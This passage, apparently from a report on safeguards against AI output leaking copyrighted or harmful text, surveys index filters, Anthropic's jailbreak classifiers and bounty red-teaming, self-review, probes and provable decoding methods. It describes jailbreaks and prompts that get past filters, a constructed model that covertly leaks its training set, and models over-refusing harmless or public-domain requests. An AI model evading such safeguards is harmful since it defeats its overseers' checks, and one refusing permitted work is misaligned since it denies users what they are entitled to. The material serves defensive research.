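The guarantee also does not limit how many shorter quotes an answer contains. In the sentence that MemFree produced, the word "lights" splits the novelist's text into runs of 45 and 40 characters. Neither reaches 50, so BloomScrub would release the sentence and the guarantee would still hold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing long quotes is necessary but not sufficient to deal with copyright risk.

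### What an index misses

An index can only match works that someone has put in it. The developer knows, or could find out, what the model was trained on, but the travel company can only guess which books to include. Personal data are even harder to index, because someone would first have to gather the phone numbers and addresses, and a phone number is much too short to reach a 50-character limit.

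Near copies of an indexed work can still go undetected, as *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on another copyright safeguard, also notes of MemFree. Looser matching catches more of them, but it needs a limit on how much the text can differ. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted the edits needed to turn a model's output into the original and accepted up to five. Some passages that the model had clearly memorized exceeded that limit because of differences in punctuation and formatting. BloomScrub avoids this problem by ignoring punctuation, but changed words can still prevent a match.

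*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out that under American copyright law, a copy can infringe if it is substantially similar to the original, even if the two are not identical. How much similarity is allowed depends on the kind of work. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, describe a range from thin to thick protection. A news article that mainly reports facts has thin protection, so anyone may report the same facts in other words. A novel with well-developed characters has thick protection, and even a thorough rewording can infringe if it keeps the characters, their relationships and the structure of the story.

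This matters a lot for BloomScrub, whose tests used only news. Paraphrasing a factual news report will often remove the legal problem along with the quote. But if BloomScrub reworded a whole chapter of the ferry novel, the result might still infringe, and the rewording could hide the leak by making it harder for the novelist to find with a text search.

Translation is the extreme case. A French version of the chapter would share almost no runs of characters with the English original, yet publishing a translation generally requires the author's permission. The index could include published translations, but the model's own translation would probably use different words.

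### What an index stops by mistake

Some false positives come from the Bloom filter itself. Ippolito and colleagues checked MemFree's filter against the reference answers for a range of standard tests to see how often it would block a perfect answer. Among summaries of scientific papers, 86.8% contained at least one match, though only 1.38% of the individual ten-token runs matched. The filter's accidental match rate was about 1%, which would give a summary that needed 200 checks an 87% chance of at least one accidental match. A bigger filter would probably eliminate most of this problem.

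Other matches are real but harmless. The filter blocked stock phrases such as "in this paper, we develop a" and the full names of laws. In the tests on summaries of US bills, 3% of the runs matched, well above the accidental rate. Matches were more common in languages other than English because GPT-Neo splits their words into more tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. In one Russian test, 42.9% of the runs matched. BloomScrub's limit counts characters, so it doesn't depend on how a model splits words.

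Long names can also be a problem for BloomScrub. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is longer than 50 characters, and a rewriting model can't sensibly change it. Without abstention, the model may leave the name in. In the CNN and Daily Mail tests, 43.3% of the long quotes that remained after rewriting contained a long name, compared with 10.5% of those in the unprotected answers. With abstention, the system would refuse to give the church's full name if it appeared in an indexed article.

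Public-domain text can enter an index inside a protected work. Suppose a modern novel opens with an epigraph from Jane Austen, "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single man...". Anyone may copy those words, but they run to more than 50 characters, so indexing the novel adds them to the filter. News articles likewise quote speeches, statutes and court rulings. *SHIELD* (2024) found that language models themselves can also be overprotective of public-domain works.

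Lawful quotation is harder to allow for, because it depends on what the user is doing. A reviewer may quote two sentences of the ferry novel to criticize them, but a website that reproduces the novel two sentences at a time probably may not, even though the matching text is the same. BloomScrub's rewording could be worse than a refusal here, because a reviewer who asks for the exact opening line may end up attributing to the novelist a sentence she never wrote.

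An operator can reduce these errors. Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving out sources that a model may acceptably repeat, such as Wikipedia and legal documents, or matching longer runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest varying the limit with the context, which would require a system that can recognize a review. Matching longer runs is simpler but lets more copying through. Copilot's 150-character limit would allow the church, the Austen epigraph and the reviewer's opening line, but it would also miss a word-for-word copy of the sentence about Marta.

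## Models that judge output: classifiers and self-reflection

Instructions for making a chemical weapon can be worded in many ways, so an index is little help in blocking them. A filter has to judge what the text means, usually by using another language model. The same approach might catch leaks that no index covers, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

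A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two that Anthropic built around its Claude models, one to check prompts and one to check answers. The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a single harmful answer is much less dangerous than a method that gets past the safeguards repeatedly.

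The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions under each heading, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples for variety, add ordinary harmless text, and train the classifiers on the whole set. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain.

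After each token Claude writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, an answer might score 0.02 when it defines a solvent, 0.3 when it names a restricted chemical, and 0.8 when it starts on purification, at which point the software would stop it. To train the classifier, the researchers label each example answer as a whole, either harmful or harmless, and penalize the classifier at every token for the distance between its estimate and that label. Unlike BloomScrub, this classifier lets a chatbot show its answer while writing it.

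Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted one that answered all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. One submission seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had been triggered.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. The thousands of hours of human attacks had tested the prototype, not this version. In automated tests, the new version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more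 computation.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers later found ways around the older design. The main change in the new design was to judge each answer together with its question. For example, "Yes, twice a day with food" may be good or dangerous advice, depending on the question.

Judging whole exchanges took 50% more compute than the older system, so the researchers looked for a first check that needed less. In the final version, a probe, a tiny classifier that reads Claude's internal activity, monitors every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the software combines the two scores. The table compares the versions. In it, a serious weakness means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

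| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, full classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The older design added about a quarter to the computation needed to run Claude, while the final version adds roughly 1%.

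The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, they would have expected three or four, so some of the improvement could be luck. They also compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop came from something other than the new design.

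### Handing a request to a weaker model

A filter can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is far more often than the 0.05% above, partly because a session can contain many requests, but mainly because Anthropic made the rules much broader.

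Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block, so that a small misjudgment is less likely to let a dangerous one through. After outside researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that stopped that method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

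In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for biology and retrained that classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. This shows how quickly a developer can adjust a filter built on written rules. Most of the biology requests Fable had been handing over were therefore of kinds Anthropic later allowed it to answer.

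The switch to another model is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that companies building on the Claude API must set it up themselves. Until the travel company from the earlier sections did so, a customer whose question about vaccines set off the biology classifier would get no answer. The classifiers also check files and search results, so something the customer never typed could set them off.

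None of these categories covers leaked training data, and a rule against leaks would be harder to teach. Instructions for purifying a restricted chemical are harmful whoever wrote them, but the sentence about Marta counting the lamps is harmless in itself. Nothing in its wording shows that it belongs to a novelist, so the judge has to recognize the book to stop it.

### Asking a model to review its own draft

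Suppose the travel company uses self-reflection with the rule "Do not reproduce more than a sentence of a book that is still in copyright", and a customer asks how the ferry novel begins. The model drafts the whole first page. The software then prompts it to check the draft against the rule. If the model recognizes the page, it can substitute a summary or withhold the answer. Otherwise, the customer receives the page. BloomScrub also has a model rewrite drafts, but it uses an index to find the copied parts.

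In an early test of this idea, *LLM Self Defense* (2023), Phute, Helbling and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They gave each answer to a fresh copy of one of the models and asked whether the answer was harmful. GPT-3.5 judged its own answers with 99% accuracy. Llama 2 was just as good at catching harmful answers, but it also flagged 9% of its own harmless ones and 38% of GPT-3.5's.

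The order of the instructions mattered a lot. When Llama 2 read the question before the text, it flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) criticizes the study for testing too few models under attack, and reports that self-evaluation held up better than dedicated moderation tools, although attackers could sometimes defeat it too.

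### Does a model share its own blind spots?

One objection to self-reflection is that a model will probably repeat its mistake when it checks its work. Tsui tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) by placing errors in solutions to maths problems and presenting them either as the model's own work or as somebody else's. Models often failed to correct an error presented as their own but corrected the same error when it was presented as somebody else's. Tsui's measure of this gap was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning.

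The models could correct themselves. When Tsui inserted a word such as "However" after the error, they fixed more of their own mistakes. This suggests that they tended to continue without correcting errors because their training data contained few examples of writers correcting themselves.

Reviewing the draft in a new session may therefore help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this so that the model reads the draft as if someone else had written it, but the paper didn't measure the blind spot directly. Phute and colleagues had already used a fresh copy of the model for their reviews, which may partly explain why GPT-3.5 judged its own answers so well. In their tests, the quality of the judge mattered more than which model had written the answers. Llama 2 was less accurate on GPT-3.5's answers than on its own.

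A new session doesn't give the model any new knowledge, though. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites research showing that a model working alone can correct itself only to the extent that it can tell what it knows. A model may be able to recite the ferry novel without connecting the words to a title, author or publication date, and a second copy of that model would have the same gap.

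The usual remedy is to use a different model as the checker, and there is some evidence that this works for harmful output if the checker is different enough. Cunningham and colleagues found that two language-model classifiers together caught only slightly more attacks than the better one alone. Combining a classifier with a probe helped much more, because the two made different mistakes.

A different model could be worse at detecting leaks, because a checker from another developer may not have been trained on the ferry novel that the first model memorized. Using an outside source of information seems more promising than relying on another model's judgment.

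### Looking up the copyright status

*SHIELD* adds an outside source of that kind. Its software compares the user's prompt, and optionally the draft, with statistical models of known works. If a long enough stretch is a likely match, the software searches the web to check whether the work is still in copyright, and it can store the result to save time on later requests. If the work is protected, the software gives the language model examples of refusing to recite the text while still answering questions about the book or summarizing it. The software doesn't intervene if the work is in the public domain.

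The researchers asked models for the openings of 50 copyrighted bestsellers, giving either the title or the first 50 words. With SHIELD, refusals rose from 49% to 100% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 95% for Llama 3. SHIELD also cut the average length of the longest passage Llama 3 copied by 74%, compared with 58% for MemFree. MemFree left the refusal rate almost unchanged because it alters the wording instead of declining the request. Readers might prefer a refusal, since the altered text can be inaccurate. In one example, Llama 3 with MemFree invented noisy neighbours for Mrs. Dursley to complain about in the opening of *Harry Potter*.

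The lookup addresses a mistake models make when they judge copyright from memory. Claude 3 Haiku refused 75% of requests for bestsellers that were out of copyright in most countries, and 81% of requests for public-domain poems. GPT-4o refused at most 2% of each. SHIELD would not block such requests, but it can't undo a refusal the developer has trained into the model.

SHIELD's detector also needs a collection of known works, as MemFree and BloomScrub do. If nobody has added the ferry novel, SHIELD never looks up its copyright status. The tests used famous works. Copyright law also varies by country, so for some books the travel company would have to decide which country's law applies to a customer abroad.

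### Probes that detect recitation

A probe might recognize a leak without any list of books. As a language model processes each token, it calculates a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probability is:

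1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

To train a probe to detect recited training data, researchers collect examples where the model is reciting and examples where it isn't, then adjust the probe's weights until it can tell them apart. The probe takes little computation because it uses activations the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

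*Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering* (Patel and Wang, 2024) compares probes trained to detect regurgitation with classifiers that read only the text. The probes needed fewer training examples and did better on a wide range of material unlike those examples. The probes in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) work on individual tokens, using activation patterns that differ between memorized text and other text.

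Patel and Wang used their probe as an output filter, discarding drafts it flagged and generating new ones. They report that this effectively reduces memorized output. However, the most strongly memorized passages may reappear on every attempt, a problem that MemFree avoids by blocking individual tokens.

False positives are a particular problem for probes. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) point out that existing measures often confuse memorization with the production of common sequences. A model can complete "two, four, six, eight" without having memorized any particular document, and a probe trained on examples that confuse the two would learn to flag that completion. Even a perfect probe would detect recitation rather than infringement, so it would also flag the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* or a standard software licence recited from memory. A sensible system might use the probe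 to decide which drafts to check with a slower lookup.

A probe also has to run where the model runs, so the travel company can't attach one to a rented model unless the developer gives it access to the activations, which developers rarely have a reason to do. If probes turn out to be the best way to catch works that nobody has indexed, the responsibility will fall mainly on developers and anyone who hosts an open-weight model.

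### Images: judging resemblance

Image generators generally don't reproduce memorized pictures pixel for pixel, as *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) notes. Characters are even harder to filter, because copyright can protect them in scenes no artist has drawn, such as Darth Vader in a bicycle accident.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 well-known characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, judged whether each generated image showed the character. When the prompt named the character, the open-weight generator Playground v2.5 produced recognizable images of about 30 of the 50. When the prompt was a 60-word description without the name, it still produced 24. Someone who asks for a plumber from a video game may therefore get Nintendo's Mario without intending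 to. Some of these descriptions also got past the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

The researchers then tried two measures that a deployer could add without changing the model. In prompt rewriting, a language model turns the request into a more generic description before the generator receives it. A negative prompt lists things for the generator to avoid, such as the character's name and typical features. The table shows the number of characters that GPT-4V recognized in Playground's images, averaged over three runs.

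| Measure | Characters recognized, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3 |
| Prompt rewriting | 14.3 |
| Negative prompt | 20.7 |
| Both | 4.3 |

Images generated with both measures matched the general request, such as "cartoon mouse", slightly better than the unprotected ones. Together, the measures cut the count from 33 to fewer than two for Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 28 to 11 for the video generator VideoFusion.

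These figures are probably a little optimistic. A negative prompt works best if it names the character, so when a user describes a character without naming it, the deployer first has to work out which one is meant. In their main tests, He and colleagues assumed that the deployer could do this. DALL·E also doesn't let customers write their own negative prompts, so a company that rents it depends on OpenAI for that protection.

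Both measures change the request and don't check the finished image. An output filter could ask GPT-4V the same question about every image before releasing it, but GPT-4V was right only 82.5% of the time. That is accurate enough to rank the measures, since the differences between them are large, but a filter that misjudged about one image in six would annoy a lot of people. Newer judges may well be better. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) uses two, GPT-4o and LLaVA 1.6, to look for copyrighted content in images, including comic characters and celebrities. It reports that changes to the image generator substantially reduced detections in every category.

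A judge of this kind must have already learned the character. An illustrator whose fox appears in a single picture book can't count on any of these models to recognize it, and He et al. left less popular characters to future research.

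## Decoding methods that carry a mathematical guarantee

Another group of methods can make copying unlikely without recognizing the protected work. They compare a model with a second model that never trained on the work, and keep the two models' output probabilities close. This puts a provable limit on the chance of a copy, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the training data that are hard to meet.

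### Near access-freeness

Under American law, someone who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore don't infringe each other's copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) turned the idea of access into a mathematical definition. For each protected work, they imagine a "safe" model trained without it, so any copy that model produced would be a coincidence. A real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution (the probabilities it gives to all possible answers) stays within k bits of the safe model's.

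The strictest way to measure the distance is the maximum divergence. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the real model answers prompt x with output y, and safe(y|x) the same probability for the safe model. The maximum divergence is the largest value, over all outputs y that the real model can produce, of:

log₂ [p(y|x) / safe(y|x)]

If this is at most k, then p(y|x) is at most 2^k × safe(y|x) for every single output. Now take any event E, meaning any set of outputs, such as everything substantially similar to the first page of the ferry novel. Adding up the inequality over all the outputs in E gives:

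p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe(E|x)

Suppose the safe model would write the sentence about Marta by chance once in a trillion attempts. If k is 10, the real model writes it at most about once in a billion.

A looser version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm over the model's outputs instead of taking its largest value. A similar bound then holds, but only if the logarithm is rarely far from its average.

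Neither version helps if a user pastes the first page into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, because the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

### Taking the smaller of two probabilities

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If the ferry novel appears only in the first half, the second model is safe for it. Likewise, the first model is safe for works that appear only in the second half. To combine the models, the software takes the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible answer, then divides each result by the sum of all of them so that they add up to 1.

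Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one of which is a passage that model one has memorized:

| Answer | Model one | Model two | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized passage | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| Ordinary answer A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.748 |
| Ordinary answer B | 0.10 | 0.299 | 0.10 | 0.249 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.401 | 1 |

Model one reproduces the passage in 60% of attempts, but the combined model does so in about 0.25%. Dividing by 0.401 multiplies the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each answer by about 2.49, so no answer can be more than 2.49 times as likely as it was under either model. Since 2.49 is about 2^1.32, k is about 1.32 bits. The passage reaches this limit exactly, because its probability rises from 0.001 under model two to about 0.0025 under the combined model.

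In general, the smaller values add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two models' probabilities. Here the distance is 0.599. This gives the main theorem for maximum divergence:

k ≤ −log₂(1 − distance)

Combining two models that mostly agree gives a strong guarantee and changes their output little. If the models have no answers in common, the method can't produce anything.

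Vyas and colleagues tested a related method on an image generator. They added copies of two pictures to its training data until the copies made up about 2% of it. The software drew images from a model trained on all the data and rejected any image whose probability was too far above what at least one of the two half-data models gave it. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 they then sampled was a copy. The proven k was about 501 bits, which means the filtered model could be up to 2^501 times as likely as a safe model to produce a given image. That factor has 151 digits, but the researchers estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of around 2^−7680, so an exact copy remains practically impossible. The estimate doesn't cover near copies.

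### Why word-by-word protection can fail

Vyas and colleagues applied their rule to text one token at a time, because nobody can list every possible answer and compare its probabilities. Their small language models lost no quality when combined, and predicted text slightly better. For the larger pair, with 350 million parameters each, k averaged 0.23 bits per token, while a token carried about 3.2 bits of information. At those averages, the probability of copying a passage falls exponentially with its length. But the passages at risk of leaking are memorized ones, which are far from average.

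Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, explain that the rule fails because it doesn't account for how the text so far was generated. Once the output reads "The ferry left at six, and Marta counted the lamps along the", even a model that has never trained on the novel may give "quay" a fair probability. Each step looks harmless, but the bits add up. At 1.32 bits per word, the eighteen-word sentence could be about 14 million times as likely as it is under the safe model.

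Their method, CP-Fuse, tracks which model has given the text so far the higher probability and shifts weight to the other one. This makes a sentence that only one model has memorized harder to continue with each word. To test this, Abad and colleagues trained pairs of models on 3,000 examples each, repeating the examples 50 times, until the models reproduced long passages. CP-Fuse cut the copying by a factor of more than 25. An earlier paper on the method, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), includes sample outputs in which the original rule reproduced substantially more memorized text than CP-Fuse. Both methods assume that no protected work appears in both halves of the data.

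### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness doesn't rule out verbatim copying, even when each work appears only once in the training data. The proof uses a deliberately bad training method that trains an ordinary model and also builds a lookup table linking a description of each work's ideas to the work's full text. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user could innocently ask for a story with the same ideas as the ferry novel. If the novel is in model one's half of the data, model one always outputs it word for word.

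In the earlier table, model one's probabilities become 1, 0 and 0, while model two still gives 0.001, 0.70 and 0.299. The smaller value in each pair is 0.001, 0 and 0. After rescaling, the memorized passage has a probability of 1, so the combined model always outputs it.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. In this example k is about 10 bits, which allows the passage to be a thousand times as likely as under model two, enough to raise its probability from 0.001 to 1. But the construction doesn't keep k below any fixed value, so k can be small for most prompts and large for exactly the prompts that lead to copying.

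Cohen's second proof shows that a model can keep k small on every prompt and still leak its whole training set, because the guarantee limits what leaks in each answer but not the total. For example, suppose a safe model answers every question by tossing a fair coin. The real model stores its training data as a string of ones and zeros, and biases the coin slightly according to one digit of that string. With k at 0.1 bits, the coin can come up heads 53.6% of the time when the digit is a one and 46.4% when it is a zero. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but the majority over enough answers reveals the digit, and repeating this for every digit recovers the whole training set.

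No company would build either of these models on purpose. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings, and the proofs show only that the definition isn't enough by itself. Cohen also cites experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi in which attackers could reliably get copies from an image generator that used a modified version of this protection.

The definition also has a legal weakness. Cohen quotes, and agrees with, an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that copying a work is still infringement even if you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The real model was trained on the novel, so a company whose model leaked the first page couldn't defend itself by pointing to a hypothetical model that wasn't. On this view, near access-freeness doesn't excuse similar output and is useful only if it makes such output rare.

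### The clean room and the blameless user

Cohen's alternative starts with the user. Engineers making a compatible version of a rival's product sometimes work in a "clean room", where they receive a description of what the product does but never see the product itself. If their version is similar, they can show they created it independently.

The clean-room definition applies the same idea to a person using a model. For each protected work, Cohen imagines a "clean room" in which the same user has a model trained on the same data, minus that work and everything derived from it. Some users would produce a copy even then, for instance by typing in a poem they know by heart. A user is "blameless" to degree β if, in the clean room, they have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to a protected work missing from the training data. A training method provides clean-room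 protection if every such user has at most a small chance, κ, of copying any protected work with the real model. The definition covers everything the user does, including repeated prompts and later edits, so it rules out both of the bad models above.

Differential privacy can provide this protection. A training method satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if adding or removing one item of training data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Differential privacy covers the trained model as well as its output, while near access-freeness covers only the output. As Vyas and colleagues point out, a model that stored its whole training set could still be near access-free if it never output any of it, but it could not be differentially private.

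Cohen's theorem also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item contains or derives from any given protected work. The dataset may include the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. Because the *Mona Lisa* is out of copyright, any number of its parodies may be included. The limit applies even to licensed parodies, because the model can still learn from them what the original looks like.

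The proof takes only a few steps. In a golden dataset, removing a protected work and everything derived from it removes at most one item. Differential privacy then limits a blameless user's chance of copying that work to e^ε × β + δ. If the dataset draws on N protected works, adding up their chances gives N times as much. The user might also copy a work that isn't in the dataset at all, which adds at most β. The total risk is therefore at most:

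(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Cohen compares a novelist like Stephen King, who might accept a one-in-a-billion risk of copying, with someone writing a wedding toast, who might accept one in ten. If ε is 5, N is 200,000 and δ is negligible, then by this formula the toast writer needs a β of about 3 × 10^−9 and the novelist about 3 × 10^−17. Cohen gives less strict targets of about 10^−6 and 10^−15, which seem to leave out the factor e^5, about 148.

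Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10^−6 or perhaps 10^−9. If so, the guarantee is barely strong enough for a use such as writing a wedding toast. The formula is probably too pessimistic, because it counts every work as a possible match for every request, even though a realistic picture of a bird, for example, will never resemble the Cat in the Hat.

The assumptions are a bigger problem. Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, but thinks tens of thousands of items would be feasible, if expensive. That could be enough for fine-tuning, but the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, and the underlying model could still leak whatever it had memorized before. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen relies on the observation that people constantly exposed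 to others' work mostly manage not to copy it.

American law usually makes people liable for infringement even if they copied by accident. Cohen is describing whom the law ought to protect, which matters for the later question of who should pay.

### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding, the two-model method that He and colleagues tested against MemFree, uses a safe model that anybody can download. This model, TinyComma, has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It writes rather badly, while the other model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, writes much better but has memorized parts of copyrighted novels. The method keeps its output as close as it can to the better model's without moving too far from the safe model's.

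How far is too far depends on an information budget, K, which the operator chooses for the whole answer. Dividing K by the maximum number of tokens gives an allowance, k, for each token. At every step, the software looks for the probabilities closest to the better model's whose KL divergence from the safe model is within the allowance. The solution is a weighted blend:

blend ∝ safe^(1 − w) × better^w

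The weight w runs from 0 (the safe model alone) to 1 (the better model alone). The software picks the largest w that the allowance permits, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the answer so far is "The ferry left at six, and Marta counted the", and there are only three possible next words. Llama, which has memorized the novel, gives "lamps" 96%, "lights" 3% and "boats" 1%. TinyComma gives them 2%, 58% and 40%. With an allowance of 0.1, the chance of "lamps" is about 11%, and with an allowance of 1 it is about 42%. From about 3.6 upward, the software uses Llama's probabilities unchanged. (He and colleagues use natural logarithms, so one unit here is about 1.44 bits.)

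Two refinements make better use of the budget. First, when the models agree, a token uses almost none of its allowance, and the software saves the rest for later. Second, the software subtracts a "prefix debt" from the budget at the start. If the better model predicts some words in the prompt much more strongly than the safe model does, the user may have typed the opening of a memorized book. The debt is the average of the five largest gaps between the two models' predictions, and subtracting it forces the software to rely on the safe model for the first few tokens. This helps because He and colleagues found that copying tends to start early in an answer.

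The tests used 16 copyrighted novels and a set of biographies, and another language model also judged the quality of the writing. The table shows each method's best scores with Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma when it closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. TokenSwap, another two-model method, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from the smaller model.

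| Method | Claims supported by web searches | Writing quality, 1 to 5 | Time per token, compared with Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 9% | 3.0 | not given |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 | 1.0× |
| R-CAD | 37% | 3.4 | 2.0× |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 | 1.3× |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | 1.1× |

Anchored Decoding also scored best among the protective methods in the other five pairs of models. A standing instruction not to copy never reached 75%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which was designed for two equally good models with different training data. Anchored Decoding causes little slowdown because TinyComma is small, and running it adds less than 3% to the computation. For pairs of models that split text into different tokens, He and colleagues made a version that works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

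These results are stronger evidence than the proof. One tested setting allows 1 per token, so a 200-token answer has a budget of 200. Suppose the safe model would write a passage with probability e^−100, or about one in 10^43. Reciting that passage with certainty uses only 100 of the budget, so the overall guarantee doesn't rule it out. The software releases the budget gradually, which makes a long recitation harder, especially near the start. He et al. also offer a stricter version based on maximum divergence. It had a better trade-off between copying and writing quality, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

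Some of the lost accuracy is probably unavoidable. A large gap between the models can mean that Llama has memorized a sentence or that it has learned an obscure fact that TinyComma hasn't, and the software holds back both. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) predicted this kind of problem. They argue that guarantees based on limiting a work's influence are too strict, because copyright deliberately leaves facts and ideas free for others to use and sometimes permits copying the author's words, as in a parody.

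Like MemFree, Anchored Decoding needs token probabilities, so the travel company couldn't add it to a rented model by itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model could use it without retraining.

### When many documents quote the same work

Suppose the sentence about Marta appears in the novel, in forty reviews and in a dozen pirated copies. A random split of the training data would put some of these 53 documents in each half. Model two might then give the three answers in the earlier example probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each answer now gives 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.95, so the combined model recites the passage 58% of the time. Yet k falls from 1.32 bits to 0.07. This looks much better, but k fell because both models have memorized the passage and therefore agree.

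Vyas and colleagues were aware of this and proposed a remedy. If a work appears in at most m documents, the developer can split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part is free of it. For the ferry novel, this would mean 54 models, each trained on about 2% of the data. Grouping related documents and keeping each group in the same half takes less computation. Pirated copies are fairly easy to group, but a review that quotes a single sentence is much easier to miss.

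The clean-room definition can handle the reviews because it removes everything derived from the novel. Differential privacy limits the effect of only one item at a time, so removing all 53 documents raises the factor e^ε to the 53rd power. With ε at 5, the resulting bound is about 10^115, which is too large to give any useful protection. Other works in the dataset remain protected as long as each appears only once.

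Anchored Decoding does better here because its guarantee depends only on what the safe model trained on, not on how many copies of the novel Llama trained on. But an openly licensed blog can quote the novel too, and the blogger has no right to license those words. Elkin-Koren and colleagues also call such guarantees too lenient, because a model can pick up one author's expression from somebody else's document. If TinyComma had memorized the sentence from blogs, both models would predict it, and repeating it would use almost none of the budget. He and colleagues acknowledge that famous quotations could leak in this way, although their safe models copied little from the 16 novels. BloomScrub would catch an exact quote of an indexed book regardless of where the model had learned it.

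A deployer can't tell from the guarantee alone whether its assumptions hold. If a developer told the travel company that k was 0.07 bits, that could mean neither model had memorized the ferry novel, or that both had. Only someone with access to the training data could find out which.

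## The New York Times v. OpenAI: how often leaks reach ordinary users

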